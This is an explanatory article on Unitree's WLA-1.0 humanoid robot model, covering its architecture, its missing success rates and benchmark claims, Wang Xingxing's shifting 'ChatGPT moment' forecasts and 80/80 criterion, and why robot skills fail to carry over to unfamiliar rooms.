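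This could greatly reduce the computation needed. A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels. If Unitree used 64 tokens for the changed region (the launch reports don't give the number), the model would make 64 choices for each prediction. That would help a robot that has to react quickly using its onboard computer.

The method also has a weakness, because pictures don't show how hard the fingers press. 智东西 lists the model's inputs as images, text, region tokens and movement tokens, but not touch or force. WLA-1.0 might predict correctly where the phone should end up and still drop it on the way. Many of its household tasks involve towels, pillows and clothes, which require less precise grip force than a wet plastic cup.

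### From tokens to motors

Unitree also turns movements into tokens, which it splits into three streams: the position and angle of the hand, the joints of the fingers or gripper, and the joints of the lower body. When the robot packs the phone, the first stream moves the hand to the table and then to the box, the second closes and opens the fingers, and the third keeps the legs steady while the robot leans.

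Each stream has its own residual quantiser, which rounds a movement in several passes. Every pass rounds whatever the earlier ones left over. If x is the movement and r₀ = x, then

r_i = r_(i−1) − (the code in list i nearest to r_(i−1))

Suppose the hand has to move 7.3 centimetres towards the phone. The first list contains 0, 5 and 10, so the quantiser picks 5, leaving 2.3. The second contains the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it picks 2, leaving 0.3. From the third, which contains −0.25, 0 and 0.25, it picks 0.25. The three codes add up to 7.25 centimetres, half a millimetre short. Unitree's system works on the same principle, but its codes describe stretches of movement instead of single distances. With three lists of 256 codes, a quantiser has to learn only 768 codes to represent nearly 17 million combinations.

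All three streams share the same time steps, so the model can learn from recordings that the fingers start to close when the hand reaches the phone, and that the legs brace before the arm lifts something heavy. Separate streams probably also make it easier to change the robot's hands, since a new gripper mainly affects one stream.

Unitree combines the region and movement tokens with images and text in one network, called UnifoLM-ER-Flow. The network can predict movements much as a language model predicts words. But its tokens are still rounded values, and motors need a smooth sequence of commands.

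WLA-1.0 adds an "action expert" to produce those commands, using a multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT). A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until the result looks like its training data. Image generators do this with pixels, while Unitree's action expert does it with the robot's next movements. The first draft might have the hand jumping 20 centimetres to the left and then 15 to the right. Over several steps, the action expert uses information from ER-Flow about the phone and the box to turn this into a single smooth reach.

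*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* proposed "world-language-action models" as a class in June 2026, before Unitree used the name. That paper's model predicts the next subtask in words, a picture of the goal, and the robot's action. Unitree's model predicts the changed region instead of a picture of the goal.

### 64 tasks and no success rates

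The same weights cover 64 tasks on the G1. Of these, 54 are tabletop tasks, such as folding towels, putting away dishes, charging batteries and tidying a pencil case. The other ten use the whole body and include making a bed, sorting out shoes and putting clothes in a washing machine. 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026) adds that the model works with a two-finger gripper and two kinds of dexterous hand.

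Covering all these tasks with one model is progress, because when every task needs its own model, adding the hundredth task takes about as much work as adding the first. It is also difficult, since making a bed has little in common with charging a battery.

The model was trained on about 2,500 hours of real-robot data. One robot would need 104 days to record that much nonstop, or more than 300 working days at eight hours a day. 机器人大讲堂 notes that an hour of remote-controlled recording yields less than an hour of usable data, so the actual recording time was longer.

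Some of the training data comes from HIW-500, a dataset Unitree published with BitRobot and Hugging Face. It has more than 500 hours of people steering G1s through household jobs in real homes. If Unitree used the whole set, it made up about a fifth of the training data. That is a good sign for the model's chances in an unfamiliar home, because the data comes from more than one.

Unitree's website shows footage of all 64 tasks, according to 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated. The longest task the article describes is taking out the rubbish. The robot walks to a coffee table, picks up a water bottle, bends down and drops it into a bag. It lifts the bag, passes it from its right hand to its left and walks to a pedal bin. It steps on the pedal, holds the lid back with one hand and drops the bag in with the other.

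That is about ten steps. At 95% success per step, the robot would finish about 60% of its attempts, and at 90% it would finish about 35%. Viewers can't tell from the film which figure is closer to the robot's actual success rate, or whether the robot does better than both.

None of the launch reports gives a success rate for any of the 64 tasks. Unitree's videos would be impressive if each showed the robot's first and only attempt, since a robot with a 95% success rate would get through all 64 tasks without a failure only about 4% of the time. But if the crew filmed each task until it worked, a robot that fails four times out of five could have produced the same videos. It would need an average of five takes per task, which a film crew could shoot in a week. At least some of the tabletop footage also runs at double speed, according to an on-screen label.

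A count of tasks also doesn't show how well the model works in new settings. Unitree could add a 65th task by recording it and training again, and the model might still fail if someone swapped the table. Wang says that success drops sharply when the objects or surroundings change. His 80/80 criterion would require Unitree to count the rooms where the model works as well as the tasks it can do.

Such a test would not take much robot time. Trying all 64 tasks five times each in ten unfamiliar rooms takes 3,200 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, that is about 107 robot-hours, or 11 hours for a fleet of ten. Resetting the rooms between attempts would take longer. Unitree will need something like this anyway if it wants its loop to improve the model, because a coding agent can't learn much from a list of tasks that each worked at least once.

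### What the benchmark scores measure

Much of the publicity was instead about ER-1's results on 16 benchmarks of perception and understanding. In Unitree's tests, ER-1 beat the other open models in the comparison on seven of them, and on some it also beat closed models. On Where2Place, which tests where an object should go, ER-1 scored 82.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.0. On EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations, ER-1 scored 88.9 and Astra scored 83.3.

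These are good results for a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to plausibly run on a robot. But they are only for ER-1, the part of WLA-1.0 that analyzes the scene. A model that can mark the right spot in a photograph may not be able to put anything there. 中金在线 reports an outside test in which GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower score, used a real robot arm to put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Unitree has published no comparable figure for WLA-1.0.

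The scores are also not strictly comparable. 机器人大讲堂 says they come from a mix of technical reports, papers and tests through the models' official interfaces, so the models did not all run with the same settings. For BLINK, where ER-1 scored 93.4, the table uses the average of only two subtasks. Such differences probably don't explain the 13-point gap on Where2Place, but they could explain a gap of one or two points on another benchmark.

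### One year of UnifoLM models

Unitree's interest in world models predates the series. In 雷峰网's transcript, Wang says that the company started work in early 2020 on a world model that generates video, was disappointed with the results and put it aside by the end of the year. It returned to the idea in 2025. He also says that AI models now take more of Unitree's money and staff than anything else it does.

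The first release, *UnifoLM-WMA-0*, came out on 15 September 2025. Unitree further trained a video generator on recordings of robots so that it could predict how an action would change the scene. The model can help a robot choose its actions. It can also act as a simulator, using the current picture and a planned movement to generate video of what should follow. The simulator would suit Wang's loop, but the project page only shows predictions next to real recordings and gives no measure of the error, so it is hard to tell how far a coding agent could rely on it.

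Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, a VLA that generates no video, followed in January 2026. Unitree trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on about 340 hours of real-robot data, then on 12 kinds of task for the G1. According to the project page, the model can "reliably complete all 12 tasks", but the page again gives no success rate. The page lists an average score of 98.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The next three models in the table scored between 96.9% and 97.1%, so LIBERO leaves little room to distinguish between strong models.

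On 7 September 2026, three days before WLA-1.0, Unitree released a 38-second video of a G1 sparring with a human boxer. The robot blocks a punch, steps back from a kick and hits back. Unitree calls it the first fully autonomous humanoid fight controlled in real time by a world model, in this case UnifoLM-X2-1.0. Sparring demands fast reactions and good balance, which are Unitree's strengths. It requires much less precision than inserting a battery into a charger, because a punch can be 3 centimetres off target and still land.

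| Model | Released | What it does | Real-robot data | Shown on real robots | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMA-0 | September 2025 | Predicts video of what an action will do | Public sets, hours not given | Several demonstrations | Yes |
| VLA-0 | January 2026 | Turns images and instructions into movements | About 340 hours | 12 kinds of task | Yes |
| OminiA-0.3 | July 2026 | Combines speech, vision and movement | Not given | Home and care tasks | No |
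| X2-1.0 | September 2026 | Spars with a person | Not given | One fight | No |
| WLA-1.0 | September 2026 | Predicts changes and generates whole-body movements | About 2,500 hours | 64 tasks | Partly, as of 14 September |

In eight months, Unitree went from 12 kinds of task to 64 and from 340 hours of data to 2,500. To continue this work, it plans to put nearly half the money from its share sale into robot models, 金融界 reports. But Unitree has given no success rates that would show whether the robots are becoming more dependable.

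### How open are the models, and who has tested them?

凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) reported on launch day that Unitree had announced it was making WLA-1.0 "fully" open source. The announcement was premature, as the first weights did not appear until the next day. By 14 September outsiders could download the reasoning model, the weights of the main network and several datasets. Unitree still listed two items as forthcoming: the weights of WLA-Base, the version with the action expert, and the code for training the model on new tasks.

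Outside researchers could therefore check how well the model understands a scene, but could not repeat the 64 tasks. A robotics laboratory would want the missing training code most, since it would need that code to add a task of its own. Unitree may simply not have finished it yet. The code repository *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) shows that Unitree did release the training code, the code for running the model and the weights for VLA-0. The licence for the weights rules out commercial use.

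No outside group appears to have published success rates for WLA-1.0 on a physical robot. Other researchers have shown more interest in Unitree's recordings than in its models. In May, Hugging Face listed about 1,900 downloads for the dishwasher recordings and 112 for the main VLA-0 model.

The recordings are also useful to people who build other robots. In *WholeBodyWAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used HIW-500 and another Unitree dataset, UnifoLM-WBT, as part of a collection of more than 4,100 hours of human and robot movement. They trained a network on the collection to predict how a body will move next, then used it in a model for TianGong 3.0, a full-sized humanoid. Several of the researchers work at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics.

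*VioLA* (Albaba, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a G1 can do in a place it has not seen. Its model picks short pieces of movement in the form of codes, and a separate controller turns these into joint commands 50 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. Human movements convert into the same codes, so the model can also train on recordings of people, which make up about 93% of its 781 hours of data. The remaining 55 hours or so come from robots, partly from UnifoLM-WBT.

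The researchers tested VioLA on a G1 in their own laboratory, with neither the room nor the objects included in the training data. They tried each task five times without any extra training. The robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at six movement tasks, such as walking, bending and sitting down, and in 31 of 35 attempts at seven tasks with objects, which included closing a laptop and hanging up a coat. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 5 of the 30 movement attempts, and a third model, Ψ₀, succeeded in none. The comparison somewhat favours VioLA, because developers normally train the other two models further on each task before using them. VioLA's training data also included these kinds of task.

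We can't infer from VioLA's score how WLA-1.0 would have done, since the tasks differ. The score does support Wang's suggestion in August that recordings of people may matter more than recordings of robots. WLA-1.0 leans toward robot recordings, with 2,500 hours of them. VioLA's main test also produced a useful score from only 65 attempts. Unitree could do as many in an afternoon, at two minutes each, with one G1 and a spare battery.

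## What did Wang predict, and how has his forecast moved?

Unitree has filmed its robots doing dozens of jobs, but Wang's forecast is about robots working in unfamiliar homes and workplaces. On 22 October he told 央视财经 that physical AI's ChatGPT moment could come next year if things go fast, perhaps the year after if they go slowly, and in about five years at the latest. He had been vaguer in a speech earlier that day, saying the breakthrough would very likely come in the next one to two years, or two to three, according to the business daily 科创板日报.

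The versions differ in both their earliest and latest dates. "Next year" could mean as early as January 2027, while a year from the speech is October 2027. The speech's range ends in October 2029, but the interview's extends to about October 2031. "One or two years" and "two or three years" are loose expressions in Chinese, like "a couple of years" in English.

Wang gave no odds for any of these years. A breakthrough in 2030 would contradict the headlines about 2027 but not what he told CCTV, and he would be clearly wrong only if 2031 passed without one. Forecasting researchers avoid this problem by asking for a probability p and grading it with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If Wang had put the chance of a breakthrough in 2027 at 40%, he would score 0.36 if it came that year and 0.16 if it didn't.

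He has stood by the forecast since. On 9 November 央视财经 repeated the same dates in a report on a wheeled robot that collects and returns guests' laundry at a Shanghai hotel. This time the dates were for AI entering the physical world, a milestone that the hotel robot, then in its final tests, had arguably already reached. Wang told business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit that the technology was close to the critical point, the news portal 中华网 reported on 18 November. But he said the hardest problem was still generalisation, meaning success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data.

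### What the 80/80 criterion leaves open

金融界's *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”最快2到3年 最慢5到10年到来* (2026) gives the August wording of the 80/80 criterion, the test for Wang's forecast: in 80% of unfamiliar settings, a robot given voice or text instructions completes about 80% of tasks.

Suppose testers take a robot to ten homes and give it ten tasks in each. It completes eight tasks in each of eight homes, and none at all in the other two. It has passed, with 64 successes out of 100. In general, if a is the success rate in the best 80% of homes and b is the rate in the rest, the overall rate is

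0.8a + 0.2b

With a = 0.8 and b = 0, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A robot that completed 79% of the tasks in every home would fail the test, although it would do more of the work overall and be useful in every home.

Wang has also worded the criterion in ways that would give different results. 高 quotes him as saying in August that the robot should manage about 80% of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar environment, such as a home. That version has no second 80% threshold, so the lowest passing score rises from 64% to 80%. *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* (纯钧, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he spoke of an 80% success rate instead of 80% of tasks. A robot that always loads the dishwasher but never manages to iron a shirt may complete 80% of a list of tasks, while one with an 80% success rate may do everything on the list but fail one time in five, so it would need constant supervision.

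None of the wordings specifies the tasks. If eight out of ten are like closing a drawer or fetching a bottle, a robot can pass without being able to cook or iron. Wang also doesn't always have homes in mind. IT之家 quotes a March 2026 speech in which his example was bringing a robot to the venue where he was speaking. 科创板日报 reports that he expects robots to spread faster in commercial services than in homes or industry, so an early test might be more realistic in a hotel corridor than in a stranger's kitchen.

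Speed and the number of attempts also matter. A robot that takes two hours to tidy a room could pass and still be of little use. A robot that succeeds on one try in three would complete about 80% of its tasks if allowed four independent tries at each, because 1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80. A robot allowed only one try would have to get each step of a ten-step task right about 97.8% of the time to reach 80%.

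Luck would also affect the result. Suppose the testers choose 20 homes with 20 tasks in each, and require at least 16 successes in at least 16 homes. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80% in every home would pass only about 9% of the time, because it would fall short in more than a third of the homes by chance. With a true rate of 90%, it would pass almost every time. Unitree would therefore want a robot well above 80% before inviting anyone to test it.

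Someone could fix these gaps in an afternoon by specifying the tasks, the time limit and the number of tries, which would make the criterion a good test. Until then, a company could choose easy tasks and announce that the ChatGPT moment has arrived.

### A forecast from 2024 that has come due

Wang's earliest dated forecast is from an April 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He said that at least one company would develop a fairly general AI model for robots by the end of 2025, and that it would more likely be an American company than Unitree. He said a robot with such a model could cross most terrain, in some respects better than a person, and do many factory jobs without manual programming, after "just a little teaching".

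No model met that description by the end of 2025. The American company Physical Intelligence came closest to the second half of it, with a robot that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. But the robot needed hundreds of practice attempts per task and people to label them, and the tests didn't involve crossing rough ground. Wang had also said that the model might take three to five years and that it sometimes depended on luck, so his longer estimate runs to 2029.

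The next forecast came from Unitree rather than from Wang. In January 2025 the company expected a breakthrough in humanoid capabilities by 2026, with better perception, comprehension and execution of tasks, and clearer commercial uses to follow within three to five years. Wency Chen reported this in *Chinese start-up Unitree sees humanoid robots in wide commercial use this decade*, from an interview with Unitree's marketing director, Huang Jiawei. Unitree's robots have improved in all three abilities since then. But if "breakthrough" means what Wang now means by it, the forecast has under four weeks left, and Wang says the critical point is still ahead.

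### One conference, four forecasts

Reports from the World Robot Conference in August 2025 differed on how soon Wang expected robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment". Liu and Qiao (2025) reported one to five years in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*. zhangxinyue (2025) reported both three to five years and one to three years in *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*. The headline of tech360.tv's *China’s Unitree Predicts Robotics’ ‘ChatGPT Moment’ Within Two Years* (2025) was bolder, but the quotation under it began "If things develop fast". Days later, South China Morning Post's *Founder of China’s Unitree sees lack of advanced AI as biggest roadblock* (2025) reported an interview in which Wang expected significant progress in three to five years.

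The simplest explanation is that Wang gave both a fast and a slow forecast, and each editor chose the one they preferred for the headline. Much the same happened in October 2026, when his fast forecast was 2027.

The test was also easier in 2025. Liu and Qiao report that a robot would have to complete one task, taking a bottle of water to a particular person in a large group, in an unfamiliar place, on its owner's instructions. By November, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025), Wang required it to complete about 80% of whatever tasks people gave it. He added that anyone who achieved this "next year or the year after" would lead the world, though that was not quite a forecast. A month later he told CCTV that the moment could come within one to two years, 纯钧 reports, so he had brought the date forward while making the test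 considerably harder.

### How the dates moved in 2026

Wang pushed the date back again in the spring. On 2 April CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reported that he expected the moment within two to three years, and the financial site 东方财富网 reported the same figure from a summit on 29 April. By August he was giving two to three years as the fastest case. The table lists his forecasts, the dates they imply and their status in early December 2026.

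| When | Forecast | Dates implied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A fairly general robot model by the end of 2025, or in three to five years | End of 2025, or 2027 to 2029 | Missed the earlier date by his own description |
| January 2025 (Unitree) | A breakthrough in humanoid capabilities by 2026 | 2026 | Not by the 80/80 criterion |
| August 2025 | Reports range from one to five years | August 2026 to August 2030 | Open |
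| December 2025 | Within one to two years | By December 2027 | Open |
| April 2026 | Within two to three years | By April 2029 | Open |
| July 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest; up to ten in his Time interview | 2028 to 2036 | Open |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028 to 2036 | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | A year or two | By October 2028 | Open |
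| 22 October 2026, speech | One to two years, or two to three | By October 2029 | Open |
| 22 October 2026, CCTV | Next year if fast, the year after if slow, about five years at the latest | 2027 to 2031 | Open |

None of these forecasts of a ChatGPT moment has come true, but most still could. Only the main date in Wang's 2024 forecast has clearly passed.

China Daily called the October forecast a "fresh judgment" and contrasted it with Wang's caution in August, but in December 2025 he had already given a range that ended in late 2027. His most optimistic estimate had moved later by a year or more and then returned to roughly the original date.

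Wang's slow case changed more than his fast case but got less attention. In August he said the wait could be as long as ten years, and two months later he told CCTV it could be five. He credited the release of GPT-6 for his new optimism. A strong new model is a sensible reason to bring the fast case forward, but a weaker reason to rule out a long wait. The slow case allows for problems that turn out harder than expected, and one good model doesn't show how many of those remain.

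Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, notes that Wang also gave a limit of five years at the latest at the 2025 conference, which meant August 2030. He gave the same limit fourteen months later, in October, which moved the deadline back fourteen months, to 2031.

### Other people's dates

Wang Xiaogang, co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime and chair of the robotics start-up ACE Robotics, predicts a date close to Wang Xingxing's but for a different reason. In March 2026 he thought humanoids needed about two more years, according to CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (2026). In August he told Laurie Chen (2026) of Reuters that he expected the ChatGPT moment by the end of 2027 and broad commercial use four to five years after that.

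His argument depends on how much data is available. GMT8 Press' *Shangtang Technology Co-founder Wang Xiaogang* (2026) reports his estimate that the industry had about 100,000 hours of data in March. ACE Robotics aims to reach 10 million hours by the end of 2027, largely by recording what happens in an environment instead of steering a robot through each task. That would be a hundredfold increase in 21 months, or a doubling about every three months.

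A July panel of researchers in Shanghai, described in 雷峰网's *姚卯青、张正友、徐丹飞等七位大佬同席，这届 WAIC 把具身未来聊透了*, gave some support to both the hopes and the doubts about data. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, said that data from real contact with objects was scarce and expensive, and that robots of different designs had no common way to represent what they learned. Trial and error in the real world was also slow and often wrecked hardware. Xu Danfei of Georgia Tech proposed recording people to get around the shortage. His team had collected 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that a robot's success at complex tasks kept rising as the data multiplied. Another company at the panel had already trained on 200,000 hours of mixed data, twice Wang Xiaogang's March figure for the whole industry, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of data.

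Whether a hundredfold increase in data would be enough depends on how much each doubling helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that robots now succeed at 40% of tasks in unfamiliar homes and each doubling adds 5 percentage points. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, which would raise the rate to 73%. At 7 points per doubling, it would reach 86%. So a small difference in the gain per doubling determines whether ACE's data target produces a ChatGPT moment in 2027 or a near miss, and that gain may shrink as the easy failures disappear.

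In August 2025 Wang Xingxing thought little of this approach. He said the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to model design, according to zhangxinyue. The two founders' agreement on 2027 is less reassuring than it looks, because they disagree about what has been holding robots back.

Wang He, the founder of the robot maker Galbot, expects the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots by the end of 2028. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), he bases this on how fast data is accumulating and signs that developers' models are becoming more alike. 中国电子报 (2026) adds a technical reason. A VLA learns only from recordings that include the robot's movements, while a world model can learn from any video but can't learn from it how far to turn each joint. Wang He expects models that combine the two to use both kinds of data.

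Wang He wants a success rate of 70% to 80% on tasks the robot has never specifically trained for. Wang Xingxing's 80/80 criterion instead requires unfamiliar places, where the tasks could in principle all be ones the robot has practised. A robot trained to load dishwashers in a thousand kitchens might do well in a new kitchen but be unable to wrap a present. It could pass Wang Xingxing's test and fail Wang He's, so part of the difference between their 2027 and 2028 forecasts may come from the definitions.

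In July Galbot gave a good demonstration of a more modest skill, coping with interference. Its robot made breakfast at a Shanghai exhibition while visitors moved the bread and kettle and put their hands over the cups. The robot found everything again and carried on. A robot needs this skill to work in a home, but Galbot showed it at its own stand, making toast, a task it could prepare for.

Gao Jiyang, whom 中国电子报 also quotes, measures progress by training time. Training a robot for a new long task on top of its general model takes about ten hours, and he thinks the industry could cut this to one hour in 2027. A robot that needed an hour of training in each new home would still fail the 80/80 criterion, which allows no such training. But many customers would accept an hour, so a commercially useful robot could arrive before Wang's ChatGPT moment.

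### The case for a much longer wait

The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that human skill with objects depends heavily on touch. Companies were training humanoids mostly on video and recorded movements, which leave touch out, so he expected the robots to fall well short of human dexterity however much of this data the companies collected.

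Some results since then count against a strong version of this argument. VioLA, which learned mostly from recordings of people, got a G1 to close a laptop and hang up a coat in an unfamiliar laboratory. But these tasks don't need delicate fingers, and Brooks's argument applies much better to tasks that do, such as threading a needle or peeling an egg. Wang's criterion lets a robot fail at a fifth of its tasks, so a humanoid could pass the 80/80 test without doing any delicate work, even if Brooks is right about its hands.

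### How much weight does Wang's word carry?

Wang Xingxing gains from optimism, as do most people who forecast timelines for humanoids. The consultancy McKinsey counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop them (Fortune, 2025). Wang Xiaogang's company collects data and expects data to bring the breakthrough. Wang Xingxing's company sells the hardware, and in 2025 he said the hardware was already more than adequate.

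In August, however, Wang didn't act like a salesman. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Unitree had raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion, and its value reached $66 billion once trading began. The next day Wang told an audience in Beijing that the breakthrough might be ten years off. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (Jungco, 2026) reports that he also admitted Unitree was "lagging" in applying AI models to real-world work. The shares fell by about 19% that day, though nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the speech.

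The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* described Wang as defining the breakthrough precisely, then playing down how soon it would arrive. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, quoted an observer who found him "notably sober" compared with the excitement over the listing.

Wang's October forecast was much shorter, and he gave it to business partners at his own company's conference, which is a reason for some suspicion. But he had given the one-to-two-year figure ten days earlier at an industry fair that Unitree didn't run. GPT-6 had also come out in the meantime. Wang credited a language model with changing his mind, although in the 2024 interview he had called it a misconception that models like ChatGPT could be applied directly to robots. He also began in October by saying that his biggest mistake was "not believing in AI enough", which is not how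 people who only want to promote their shares usually begin.

His record partly supports that confession. A few years before 2024, an investor asked whether Unitree would ever build humanoids, and Wang said it never would, "even if it kills us". He thought, correctly, that traditional methods could not handle such complicated machines, but he didn't foresee how quickly reinforcement learning would replace those methods. Unitree started work on humanoids in 2022 and became the largest maker within about three years.

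He has also been too cautious about sales. In August 2025 he predicted that humanoid shipments would double every year, zhangxinyue reports. Unitree's roughly 5,500 humanoids made up over a quarter of the world market in 2025, so the total was at most about 22,000. Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to an industry body that Jungco cites. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it.

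Wang has been too pessimistic about humanoid hardware and sales, and too optimistic about when a general robot model would arrive. His 2027 forecast is also about when such a model will arrive. His only comparable forecast that anyone can check missed its date, but he had hedged it, and one miss is very little evidence.

### Do lessons from other AI forecasts apply to robots?

People who doubted that AI would progress quickly have mostly been wrong recently. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of them. Newer models soon did far better, so anyone who judged the pace of progress by the first scores greatly underestimated it.

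If robots improved in the same way, Wang's 2027 forecast could be about right. There is some reason to expect this, because a robot's "brain" increasingly contains the same kind of general model whose progress many people underestimated. Sceptics who were wrong about these models' progress in maths have no obvious reason to be confident that robots won't soon learn to wash dishes.

But a model can practise maths entirely on a computer, whereas someone has to take a robot into unfamiliar homes to find out whether it works there, and its failures sometimes break things. Even if the robot's general model improved, there would still be problems of touch and grip that skill at maths won't fix.

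Driverless cars may be the better comparison, because they also had to work in places their makers had not prepared. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, but it never did. Other companies later ran driverless taxis in a number of cities, though the early services covered chosen areas rather than 80% of unfamiliar roads.

Wang's fast case therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but 2027 looks too early for the 80/80 criterion, given his own record and the nature of the problem. A date between 2028 and 2031 seems more likely. A narrower success in 2027 seems much more plausible, such as a robot that tidies most hotel rooms of a type it has practised in.

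## Why do robots that succeed in one room fail in the next?

A robot that tidies its maker's meeting room every day may fail in the meeting room next door. Wang described this problem in his August speech. With enough recordings from a fixed setting, many models succeed there close to 100% of the time, but the rate drops sharply when the objects or the room change even slightly. The robot usually moves roughly as it should, then misses in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a grasp. According to 高, Wang blames this on the model's inputs and outputs not matching what the physical robot does.

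Published tests confirm the drop, but its size varies greatly between models. They also suggest that the physical mismatch is only part of the cause.

### The last few centimetres

A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has only 5 millimetres to spare on each side of a cup 7 centimetres wide. A one-centimetre error hardly matters while the robot crosses the room, but it is enough to knock the cup over when the gripper reaches for it. Several smaller errors can also add up to more than 5 millimetres. The angles and distances below are invented.

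The first is camera calibration, which means knowing exactly where the camera points. If the camera's true angle differs by θ from what the software assumes, an object at distance d appears in the wrong place by about

e = d × tan θ

With d = 60 centimetres and θ = 1°, the error is about 10 millimetres.

Delay adds to this, because the scene can change while the model computes. In the VioLA tests on a Unitree G1, Albaba and colleagues measured a delay of about 160 milliseconds per prediction. A cup sliding at 10 centimetres a second moves about 16 millimetres in that time. The robot also keeps following its previous plan while it waits, so it can jerk when the new plan takes over. VioLA uses a method from Physical Intelligence that makes each new plan continue the movements already under way. When the robot was standing still, this method cut the largest jump between successive motion commands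 to about a fifth.

Joints also have some play, because small gaps between the gear teeth let a joint move slightly while its motor stays still. Play of 0.2° at the shoulder shifts a hand 60 centimetres away by about 2 millimetres, and play in the elbow and wrist adds to that.

Contact forces are harder to correct for, because a camera can't measure them and the fingers often hide the point of contact. VioLA's hand controller sets finger positions without force feedback. In the main object tests, three of VioLA's four failures came from knocking over a shampoo bottle while reaching for it, and the fourth came from dropping a coat after grasping it. In a separate test, the robot failed all five attempts to carry a bottle.

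Even two robots of the same model may differ slightly in camera angle and gear wear, so a movement that works on one can miss on the other. *RDT2*, a paper presenting a general-purpose robot model, describes most existing systems as working well only on the hardware they were trained on. Larger models can sometimes transfer a skill to a different robot. The Decoder reports that the model π0.7 got a two-armed industrial robot to fold T-shirts with 80% success, although nobody had recorded that robot folding anything.

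Training in one room can hide such errors. If the camera is always 1° off and the cup always stands 60 centimetres away, the network learns to reach 10 millimetres to one side. In the next room the cup might be a metre away, where the same 1° error shifts the reach by 17 millimetres. The learned correction leaves the hand 7 millimetres off, and the gripper hits the cup.

Language models don't have an equivalent problem, as Wang pointed out in August. A word enters and leaves the model as a number from a fixed list, and number 4,812 means the same thing on every computer. A robot's arm, however, may travel 9.8 centimetres when its controller commands 10. Worn gears or bad lighting won't change the word a language model chose, though the model can still choose the wrong word, and one early mistake can spoil a long answer.

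### Twenty steps in a row

In a long job such as the 15-step fridge task, the success rates of the individual steps multiply. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes the job in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes in 36% of attempts. To finish in 80% of attempts, it needs a success rate of 0.8^(1/20) ≈ 98.9% at every step.

In *Look Before You Move* (2026), a real mobile robot ran a model trained in simulation, with a limit of 15 steps per task. It completed 38% of its tasks from start to finish. If every task had used all 15 steps, that would mean a success rate of about 94% per step.

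This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job. But a person who drops a towel picks it up again, and a robot can learn to do the same. Suppose it notices and can undo a share r of its failures, and gets one more try each time. If the second try is as likely to work as the first, the success rate per step rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × r × p

The table shows how often the robot would then finish all 20 steps.

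| Success per step, first try | No retries | Recovers from half its failures | Recovers from 80% | Recovers from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 57% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and always recovers from its mistakes does better than one that gets each step right 99% of the time but never recovers. This suggests that Unitree could gain more from teaching its robots to notice a missed grasp than from making each grasp slightly more accurate.

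Real retries will help less than the table suggests, because the cause of the first miss is often still there. A robot with a badly calibrated camera may reach for the same wrong spot again. Some failures also can't be undone, such as spilling a full cup. But a robot can also change its approach when it retries. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a humanoid from the American company Figure misses the last object on a living-room floor and tries again from a different angle.

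### Tests with new objects and in new homes

The drop Wang describes is real, but its size varies by model. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four models on real robots. The tasks were cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar conditions and lost about 13 percentage points when the objects were new. ACT, a smaller model that learns each task from scratch, fell from 48% to 5%. Wang's description fits ACT much better than π0, which was first trained on a wide range of robot data.

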